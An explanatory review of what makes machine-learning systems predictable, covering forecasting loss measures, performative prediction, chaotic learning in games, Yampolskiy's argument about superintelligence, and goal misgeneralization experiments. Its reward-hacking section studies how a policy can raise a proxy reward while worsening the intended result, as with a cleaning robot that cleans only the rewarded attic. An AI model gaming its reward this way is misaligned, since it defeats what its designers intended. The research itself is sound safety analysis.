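# How vague goals, complex environments and interaction affect the predictability of machine-learning systems

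## What it means for a learned system to be predictable, stable and explainable

Machine learning produces programs, called learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules written by hand. Learned systems play board games, rank news feeds, drive taxis and answer questions, and even their developers often cannot say exactly what one will do in a new situation. Several researchers have proposed that prediction gets harder as a system's goal becomes vaguer, its surroundings become less predictable, and it interacts with more people and other systems. Testing that claim requires care over terms, because "unpredictable" can mean that a system behaves differently each time, that it does something nobody wanted, or that nobody can foresee or explain what it does.

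### Rewards and policies

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that acts on its surroundings. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* describes one with two internal states, off and heating, in a room that may be cold, comfortable or hot. An engineer can write down the right response to each of the six combinations: heat when the room is cold, switch off when it is hot, and otherwise carry on as before. Even this thermostat is an agent, meaning a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal and responds to the results. It is not a learned system, because the engineer wrote the rules.

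Now suppose the engineer leaves the table of responses blank and lets training fill it in. At each step the controller receives a reading of the room (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). One step later it receives a new reading and a number, the reward. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* takes this loop as the basic problem of the field. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, for example one point for every minute the room is comfortable, minus a fifth of a point for every minute of heating. The policy is the mapping from states to actions that training produces. A policy may give a probability for each action instead of a fixed response, as Datawhale's *Introduction to RL* notes.

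The engineer has now stated what to achieve and left open how to achieve it, as Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving the method open causes much of the difficulty. One policy might heat the room in short bursts and another in long ones, and if both earn the same reward, training favours neither. A goal, prompt or training set is underspecified when several different behaviours satisfy it equally well.

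A second difficulty comes from the environment, which is everything outside the system that affects its inputs or the results of its actions, including people and other systems. If the controller was trained in January in a house with small windows, it may do badly in July or in a house with large ones. This kind of difference between the situations a system meets in training and in use is called distribution shift. It limits what observers can know as well as what the system can do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer who has only watched an agent act can predict its behaviour in an environment where nobody has seen it before. They assumed that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derived bounds on its behaviour in the new environment. Those bounds are a theoretical limit on what can be inferred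 from behavioural data alone.

### The claim and its three conditions

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes Rahwan and Cebrian as saying that complex agents show behaviours that even their own programmers cannot predict precisely, and that these behaviours appear only through interaction with the world and with other agents. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) argues that when a task passes from a person to an autonomous system, the system has to interpret the environment and the goals itself, and designers can no longer bound either in advance. It says that networked systems that negotiate with one another then add "a potential explosion of uncertainty in the global state". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the weaker claim that passive and obedient systems tend to be more predictable than autonomous ones.

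A developer interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that the team had removed functions from its system to make it more predictable, and that the system had fewer unexplained results afterwards. This is one person's account. Removing functions may both narrow the goal and simplify the environment, so it is hard to say which change helped.

The first condition in the claim is goal specificity, or how fully the stated goal determines which behaviours count as correct. *Agent Design Space* illustrates the range with a delivery robot. The robot either meets the goal "Deliver coffee to Chris" or does not, but it can meet "Clean up the lab, and put everything where it belongs" only to some degree, and two people may disagree about the degree. The second condition is the predictability of the environment. The robot's wheels may slip, so the same command moves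 it a different distance, and a cup left on a desk may or may not count as delivered. The third condition is interaction. Other robots compete for the power outlets, and children may try to trick the robot.

The textbook treats preferences, uncertainty about effects and the number of agents as separate but interacting dimensions of design. According to the textbook, acting at random is often the best policy when there are other agents, because an opponent can exploit a fixed policy, so variable behaviour is not always a fault.

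Five systems show how the conditions combine in practice.

- A Go program has a goal that the rules settle completely, a board that changes only as the rules allow, and a single opponent.
- A controller for the cooling of a data centre has a numerical goal (hold the temperature within limits for the least energy), conditions such as weather and computing load that vary within a fairly well-known range, and few other agents to deal with.
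- A driverless taxi has a definite destination but must balance safety, speed and comfort on the way there, in streets full of drivers and pedestrians who react to it.
- A feed-ranking system, which sets the order in which people see posts on a social network, works towards exact figures such as clicks that stand in for something much vaguer, and both readers and writers of posts may change their habits in response.
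- A general-purpose assistant receives a new goal with each request, often a loosely worded one, and its environment is whatever documents, programs and people the request happens to involve.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate three systems from 0 to 5 on the complexity of their goals and on their power over the environment. The Go program AlphaGo gets 2 for goal complexity and 1 for power, Waymo's driverless taxi gets 4 for both, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older assistant with access to software tools, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for power. Complexity is different from vagueness. A taxi with an exact destination scores as high on goal complexity as an assistant with a loosely worded request, and the scale includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives only at level 5.

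Comparing the five systems could not settle the claim. Vague goals, open environments and interaction with other agents tend to occur together. If the assistant proved harder to predict than the Go program, any of these three conditions could be the cause, as could the many differences in how developers built the two systems.

### Three properties that can come apart

An outcome is valid if it is acceptable on the measure that matters, such as correctness or safety. A system is predictable to the extent that someone can accurately forecast, before it runs, whether its outcomes will be valid. It is stable to the extent that its behaviour stays the same across repeated runs, small changes to the input, updates to the model, and time. It is explainable to the extent that someone can correctly explain afterwards why it behaved as it did.

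The use of these terms varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency (the same behaviour under identical conditions) from robustness (a graceful decline when conditions change), both of which fall under stability as defined above. It uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean a system's own ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sets two separate requirements for military AI: it should do what people expect, and it should do so for intelligible reasons.

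Predictability, stability and explainability are separate properties because a system can have one without another. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. It may be perfectly stable too, but it is useless. They also consider a classifier that gives every input the same label. It is completely stable and easy to explain, but predicting which of its answers will be wrong requires knowing the right answers, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

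A system can also be predictable without being stable. An assistant that drafts the same wedding invitation ten times may produce ten different texts, all of them acceptable. Its behaviour is unstable in the ordinary sense, but anyone could predict that the next draft will be acceptable too. Prediction is also possible without explanation, as when a passenger knows from experience that a certain car drives badly in fog but has no idea why. Conversely, an investigator may work out exactly why a car braked even though nobody could have predicted it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish explanation, which comes after the event, from prediction, which comes before it and need not involve running the system.

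### A measure of unpredictability

Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected forecasting loss that any predictor in a chosen family can reach. In slightly simplified notation:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is a task (say, one trip), s the system (the car) and u the user. V is the validity of the outcome and v its observed value. A predictor p̂ takes the task, system and user and returns a probability for each possible value of V. S is the loss, a penalty for the gap between forecast and result. It must be strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest average loss only by stating the true probability. E is the average over all possible cases. F is the family of predictors permitted under a budget, for example formulas that use at most two facts about the trip.

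The Brier score, one such loss, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average validity, 62.5%, but differ in where they fail. Two simplified cars are enough to show how the score works.

The first car succeeds on every straight road and fails on every winding one, and 37.5% of its trips are on winding roads. A predictor given the road type forecasts 1 (success) for straight roads and 0 (failure) for winding ones. These forecasts are always right, so the car's unpredictability is 0.

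The second car also succeeds on 62.5% of trips, but its failures fall at random. No fact about the trip helps, and the best available forecast is 0.625 every time. The expected loss is then

0.625 × (0.625 − 1)² + 0.375 × (0.625 − 0)² = 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.23.

A forecaster who promised success on every trip would do worse, with a loss of 0.375. The two cars have the same average performance, but a passenger can use the first safely by keeping to straight roads and has no similar way to use the second safely. Predictors of success can therefore identify safe operating limits for a system that is unreliable overall.

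The result depends on F. If the forecaster cannot see the road, the best forecast for the first car is also 0.625, and its unpredictability rises to 0.23 although the car has not changed. Of Zhou and colleagues' six cars, some can be forecast from one fact about the trip (how winding or how foggy it is) and some require both. For the last two, simple formulas fail, and there may be no pattern to find. A system is therefore always unpredictable relative to a forecaster with certain information and means.

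The result also depends on the success rate. When failures are random, the Brier score of the best forecast is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, which peaks at 0.25 when the system succeeds half the time. If a vaguer goal lowered success from 95% to 60%, unpredictability would rise from about 0.05 to 0.24. But unpredictability would fall from 0.24 to about 0.05 if success dropped from 40% to 5%, even though the system had become worse. An experiment that reports only success or only unpredictability can therefore mislead.

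### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The forecaster who cannot see the road faces reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which better information or a better model would remove. The second car fails by chance, so its uncertainty is irreducible (aleatoric). The two kinds of uncertainty look the same in a record of a thousand trips that omits the shape of the road, because about 625 successes in no obvious order fit either car. Showing that a system is predictable takes only one good predictor. It is harder to show that a system is unpredictable, because a better predictor may exist even if every one so far has failed.

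An outcome can be easier to forecast than the actions that lead to it. Zhou and colleagues rate the full behaviour of the environment as very hard to predict and the full behaviour of the AI system as hard, but the validity of the result as potentially predictable. Exactly when a taxi brakes depends on every pedestrian and vehicle along the route. Whether it arrives safely usually does not, because many sequences of braking and steering end in a safe arrival. Some uncertainty remains, since another car may swerve without warning. The forecaster can also choose a measure that is easier to predict. But the ordering can reverse, as with the classifier that has only one label. Its output is known in advance, but it is hard to know when that output will be right. For the claim under test, the taxi example means that busier surroundings could make a system's actions much harder to foresee while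 leaving its success about as predictable as before.

When a system's environment includes people, it is less clear which kind of uncertainty is involved. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) asks whether people are unpredictable in principle or only because we lack data and computing power. It leans towards the first view, citing the argument that no model simpler than a complex system can capture it properly, but grants that people have habits and fairly stable patterns of behaviour. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds a reason why more data may not help: people who expect a system to predict them may change their behaviour in response. Designers can keep the problem manageable by treating everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, but that assumption fails once others adapt, and using the system then causes a distribution shift. The argument does not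 establish how large this effect is in practice, which is an empirical question.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Mathematical results show what must follow from stated assumptions, but not how often real systems satisfy them. Controlled experiments can vary the goal, the environment or the number of agents while holding the rest fixed, so they are the best guide to cause and effect, but their settings are usually much simpler than a street or an office. Measurements of systems in everyday use, such as cooling controllers, driverless taxis and feed ranking, come from real settings, but many things differ at once, which makes causes harder to isolate. A case report shows that a certain kind of failure can happen, and sometimes how, but is little guide to how common it is, because people don't write reports when nothing goes wrong. Tests of explanation and forecasting measure most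 directly whether people or programs can explain or predict a system's behaviour, but the results apply to the particular people or programs tested.

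## Mathematical results on vague goals, reacting environments and interacting learners

Researchers have mostly studied vague goals, reacting environments and interacting learners in separate mathematical models. A vague goal causes failure when the reward a designer wrote down rises while the outcome the designer wanted gets worse. When the environment reacts or several learners interact, training may never settle. There is also an argument that no observer can foresee all the decisions of a system more intelligent than themselves.

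### When the stated goal differs from the intended one

People who train a system by reward can rarely write down exactly what they want. Instead, they write a proxy for the true reward, which is the reward function that would score behaviour as they would themselves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a change to a policy that increases its proxy reward could reduce its true reward.

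Their definition compares policies two at a time. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π, the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but worsens the result. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. This definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even though one is better.

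Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point but gives the robot a proxy reward that counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

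Suppose the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom and forgets only the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot's plan can only include or leave out each room. A plan with a higher score must include at least one more rewarded room, and losing the forgotten kitchen can at most cancel that gain. Roughly, an omission is harmless if the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that the reward includes. Approximate weights can also be safe, such as equal rewards for rooms that are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards are unsafe because the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

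Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy becomes a problem again if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 by both measures. Switching from the first plan to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

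The proof is easiest for policies that can remember the past, because such a policy can choose at random between two plans at the start and follow the chosen one to the end. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable, neither reward is constant, one policy is best by both, and another is worst by both. A mix of the two plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both values increase linearly from their minimum to their maximum, so any other policy π has the same proxy value as some mix and the same true value as some mix. Suppose π matches the 30% mix by the proxy and the 70% mix by the true reward. The 50% mix then has a higher proxy value than π but a lower true value, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mix by both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

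Policies that look only at the current state need a different proof, because they cannot stick to a coin toss made at the start. In a corridor, for example, such a policy cannot pick left or right at random once and then keep to it, because it chooses afresh at every step. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues used visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state on average, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. If a policy gives every action some chance, small changes to it can shift the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows. If two weighted sums do not increase in the same direction, some small shift will therefore raise one and lower the other.

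Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Considering only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets still leave room for small shifts in every direction. A finite list does help, because for any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In a finite environment, all the deterministic policies form such a list, which is why the robot with yes-or-no plans could safely ignore the kitchen.

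Even then, the designer may have little freedom. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of those 12, a simplified proxy can give equal value to only one particular pair of policies without giving all four the same value.

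The theorem gives only limited support to the claim that vaguer goals make systems less predictable. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so a reward that is wrong by a thousandth of a point and a reward that leaves out most of what matters can both be hackable, and the theorem does not rank them. It also applies equally to simple and complicated environments. It shows that a bad switch exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues stress this last limit, remarking that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that a dishwashing reward would rank that behaviour badly. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained agents exploit a proxy.

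The theorem is also about validity, not predictability. A robot that cleans only the attic every day does the wrong thing, but its behavior is easy to predict.

Later work has tried to define reward hacking in a way closer to practical concerns. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under its definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This excludes the many harmless disagreements that count under the stricter definition, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar definition and proves that the best policy under its repaired reward never does worse than the reference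 policy, a useful guarantee that can hold even when the proxy fails the test of Skalse and colleagues.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the cleaning example, the house stayed the same whatever the owner wrote down, but many environments react to a system's predictions. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are about. When a developer ignores this influence, it looks like distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues studied when such retraining converges.

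Write θ for the parameters of the model and D(θ) for the population of cases that results when people use that model. Retraining picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on the population that the last model produced:

θ_next = the value of θ′ that minimises the average loss on D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its use brings about returns the same model. Retraining changes nothing because the model already fits that data.

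Their main theorem guarantees that retraining reaches a stable point under a condition on three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models differ by a distance d, the populations they produce differ by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between populations by the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
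- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A sharply curved loss holds its minimum in place, while the minimum of a nearly flat one slides easily.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Two starting models at distance d produce populations at most εd apart. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, and because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most βε/γ. When this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to one point by the Banach fixed-point theorem.

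For example, suppose a charity's website displays a model's prediction of the average donation, and donors give more when the displayed figure is higher. When the site displays θ euros, the average donation is 10 + εθ euros. The model uses squared error as its loss, for which β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ.

| Round of retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
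|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Eventually | settles at 20 | grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, each extra euro on display adds 50 cents to the average donation. The prediction starts 20 euros from the stable point, and each retraining halves that gap. With ε = 1.2, the stable point is −50, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. Real donors would stop following the displayed figure long before it reached a million euros. The divergence shows that the model will not settle near its starting point, but the linear formula can't be used to predict where real donors would stop.

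The unstable run is easy to predict for anyone who knows that ε is 1.2, because they can calculate every future value of θ. A feedback loop can therefore destroy stability without making the system unpredictable to an informed observer. But an observer who sees only the first two predictions, 0 and 10, cannot tell the two runs apart.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the condition is tight, meaning that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, retraining never settles in some cases. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Drivers would behave roughly like this if they all avoided a road once an app predicted a jam.

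The condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so particular systems may converge without meeting it. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues took 18,357 records from a real dataset and let simulated applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. A method that adjusts the model slightly each round instead of refitting it completely also converged when reactions were weak, although even the weakest reactions tested were too strong to meet the theoretical condition for that method. The applicants' reactions followed a formula that the researchers chose.

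A stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers for their formula, the stable forecast is 75% heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. This higher forecast has a lower loss because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A system that minimises its own loss in a reacting environment can thus benefit from making people more predictable, even if its forecasts become less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitable losses, stable models and lowest-loss models lie close together when the sensitivity is small.

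Two papers extend the framework to settings closer to current practice. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), the population depends on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which makes sense because people react to predictions and never see the parameters. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) covers how to estimate unknown quantities, with margins of error, while repeated retraining changes the population.

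The important variable in this theory for the claim under test is how strongly the environment reacts to the model. Even a very complicated environment may barely react, in which case retraining settles quickly. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, regardless of when it is used. That assumption fails if the people or programs reacting to the model are also learning, as pricing algorithms do when they compete in one market.

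### Learners that adapt to one another

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each choose every move a third of the time are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied whether players who learn from experience would reach this equilibrium. Each simulated player used reinforcement learning to adjust how often it chose each move, to improve its average score. In the zero-sum version, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the learning process showed Hamiltonian chaos, a kind of motion known from physical systems without friction. The players' strategies followed simple or very complicated paths, depending on where they started. In a version that was not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found chaotic transients, which are periods of chaotic movement that eventually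 end.

Chaos here means that fixed rules determine every step, with no element of chance, but a tiny difference in the starting point can lead to a very different path. A small error in measuring the starting point therefore eventually ruins a forecast, although an observer with perfect information could still calculate the whole path.

Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves and a circular payoff structure. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied whether chaos is typical of larger games. They gave two players 50 moves each, drew the payoffs at random from a normal distribution, and kept them fixed while the players learned. A parameter, Γ, set the correlation between the two players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum at Γ = −1, and the two players' payoffs are independent at Γ = 0.

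The players learned by experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists developed to describe how people learn in laboratory games. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and chooses move i with probability

x_i = exp(kQ_i) / Σ_j exp(kQ_j).

The number k is the intensity of choice. At k = 0 the player chooses all moves equally often, and at a high k a small lead in score makes one move dominate. After each step the player updates the scores:

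new Q_i = (1 − a) × old Q_i + the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current strategy.

The number a is the rate of memory loss. At a = 1 only the last step counts, and at a = 0 all past steps count equally. Because the update uses the average payoff, nothing is random after the game is drawn.

Galla and Farmer found that players' strategies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. When memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated, the strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most irregular runs, the probability of a move could stay high for a while and then fall as low as 10⁻⁷². In the chaotic runs, the players' payoffs alternated between calm periods and bursts of large change.

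How much this harms prediction depends on how many quantities vary independently along the chaotic path. Galla and Farmer note that if there are few, a careful observer can look for similar moments in the past and forecast from those. If there are many, close matches are so rare that no reasonable amount of data is enough. This led them to conjecture that some games are unlearnable, because any learning method would end in this kind of chaos. The conjecture remains unproven, and they tested only one family of learning rules, so their results don't show that every rule must fail.

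Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, used the same learning rule and the same sort of random game to study the effect of adding players. The range of settings in which learning reaches a single fixed point shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. This is probably the result on interaction closest to the claim under test, since the number of agents varies.

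The players' interests determine what replaces the single fixed point. Sanders and colleagues found that the region of chaos grows when interests conflict. When players have shared interests and long memories, learning settles on one of several fixed points, and it is difficult to know in advance which one. The effect of an extra player is clearest in zero-sum games, where chaos with two players appears only in the limit of vanishing memory loss relative to the intensity of choice, but with three or more it occurs across a whole range of settings.

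The evidence for large numbers of players is mostly analytical. A game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs, too many to simulate easily. Sanders and colleagues therefore combined simulations of small games with an approximate calculation for games in which each player has very many moves. The calculation assumes that memory loss and intensity of choice are small. Their shrinking region is a share of parameter settings in random games, not of the games that people or programs actually play. Real interactions have structure that random payoffs lack, as when drivers all want to avoid congestion.

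Congestion games are a useful test because they have long been the standard example of learning that settles, provided the learners adapt slowly enough. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved that fast learners can become chaotic even in these games. Their model has a very large population choosing between two options, each of which becomes less rewarding as more people choose it. The learners shift towards whichever option has been more rewarding, and different groups may start with different habits and learn at different speeds.

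Take a wide road and a narrow one, with delays that are equal when 60% of drivers use the wide road. If all drivers learn at the same speed s, the model gives the share x on the wide road in the next round as

x_next = x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(s(x − 0.6))).

Half the drivers start on each road. At s = 5, the share on the wide road goes from 50% to about 62%, then to just under 60%, then to just over 60%, and the traffic has nearly settled. At s = 20, it goes from 50% to 88%, then 3%, then almost 100%, then 47%, because the drivers react to the last jam at the same time and create the next one. The number of drivers, their interests and the roads are the same in both runs, and only the speed of learning, s, differs.

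Bielawski and colleagues proved that when the two options have different costs, fast enough learning leads to chaos. They also proved that the share of the population using each option, averaged over time, still converges to its equilibrium value. An observer could therefore forecast the wide road's average traffic over a year quite accurately but forecast tomorrow's traffic very poorly. The fluctuations can still lengthen drivers' delays. If the wide road's share alternated between 20% and 100%, it would average 60%, but in this example the average delay would be two thirds higher than with a steady 60%, because crowded days add more delay than quiet days save.

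By contrast, Bielawski and colleagues explain that chaos does not lower the players' average payoffs in the zero-sum games of Sato and colleagues, since over time each player still obtains the best value the game allows. Whether chaos makes everyone worse off can therefore depend on the game.

These results cover simple learning rules with fixed settings. They do not cover neural networks that train on millions of games, language-model assistants that negotiate in words, or learners that change their rule when they notice it is failing. The results show that interaction alone can produce unpredictable paths, without a vague goal or random surroundings, because every player in these models has an exact payoff and the game never changes.

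Planning is a separate difficulty, because even an agent that knows the rules of its environment has to compute what to do. For one agent that sees only part of its environment, finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with two or more cooperating agents, each with its own partial view, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

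### Observers who are less intelligent than the system

The results so far concern the system and its surroundings. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that the observer's own abilities also limit prediction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if we know the goals.

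His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as a system more intelligent than any human, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Even if we accept every step, the argument shows only that no person can predict all of the system's decisions, not how many a person could predict. When a chess program has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict it, however strong the program is. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also suggests, as a heuristic, estimating an observer's surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence, but he gives no measurements.

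The step from predicting a system's decisions to matching its intelligence is also open to doubt. An engineer with a copy of the program, the same inputs and a fast enough computer could run the copy first and see its decisions without understanding any of them. Yampolskiy could reply that the engineer and the computer together are then as intelligent as the system. That would save the proof, but the limit would then apply only to people without such tools.

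Unpredictability does not require a gap in intelligence either. Yampolskiy quotes the point, from the AI safety reference site Arbital, that a system less capable than a person overall may still surprise people if it searches among options they find hard to explore. The players in the chaotic games above follow just two lines of arithmetic, yet they are hard to forecast.

The best-known reply uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion. Its developers could not predict its exact moves, because they would then have been champions themselves, but they could expect it to play for a win. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes this as a balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. The Arbital contributors go further and hold that as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less sure of its exact actions and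 more sure of the final result.

An engine that beats amateurs in 99 games out of 100 has an unpredictability of only about 0.01 by the measure that Zhou and colleagues proposed, even for a forecaster who doesn't know how the pieces move. Yampolskiy accepts the point about outcomes and compares it to physics, where we can usually predict the result of a process without following each atom. The chess reply shows that we may be able to predict what will happen even when we cannot predict the engine's moves, but it does not refute his theorem, which is about actions.

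The chess reply holds only if the forecaster knows the goal, the system is good enough to reach it, and there is no opponent of similar strength. Against an equal engine, the result is about as uncertain as the moves. The condition about goals matters most here. The rules of chess define winning completely, but Yampolskiy notes that in many real cases people know the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better, and that most of the many paths to a desirable state have unwanted side effects. If we forecast only that a capable system will reach such a goal, we still know little about which state of the world it will bring about.

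The same difficulty appears with the cleaning robot. Knowing that the robot is competent and that its owner rewards only a clean attic, we can predict that the attic will be clean but not whether the kitchen will be. Greater intelligence makes success at the stated goal easier to predict, but it makes the intended outcome easier to predict only to the extent that the stated goal captures it.

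## Experiments that vary how fully the goal is stated

Part of a goal can be missing from a training set, a reward function or a written request. Experiments from 2020 to 2022 studied omissions in training sets and reward functions, using image classifiers and small game-playing agents that are far behind current systems. These experiments still show the problem in a simple form because the researchers controlled exactly which parts of the goal training left unspecified. More recent experiments use language models, which take their goal as text, so a researcher can delete one requirement and keep the rest.

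### Gaps in training data and rewards

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, which resembles the training data but was not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how much of a classifier's behavior this accuracy leaves undetermined. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. Only the random seed, which sets the network's starting point, differed.

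The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests, which use inputs that deliberately differ from the training data. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the distorted ones. Two copies gave different labels to about half the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with about a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

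The fall in average accuracy is ordinary distribution shift, but the spread in accuracy between copies is due to underspecification, since a shift that affected every copy in the same way would leave them equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread among ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal images when they tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied between copies for several skin types, but chance could easily explain the variation in all but one.

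This experiment measured how much of a model's behavior a single training set left undetermined, rather than comparing a vague goal with an exact one. Each trained copy may give the same photograph the same label every time, but copies from different training runs can differ. A hospital that retrained its model could therefore get one that behaves differently on a new camera, even though every routine test gave the same result.

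In other cases an incomplete training set produces the same wrong behaviour every time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, whichever random seed they were trained from.

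The reward function in this game was correct, but in the original training levels the same behavior achieved both goals. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often, and more random levels helped further. Because Langosco and colleagues varied the share of these levels and kept the game the same, their experiment tests goal specificity fairly directly.

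Later work confirmed the result and showed why an agent's success rate should be compared with a simple baseline. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could cope with coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its rightmost fifth. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a simple script that moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. It was probably just better than the script at avoiding monsters and lava on its way to the right-hand wall.

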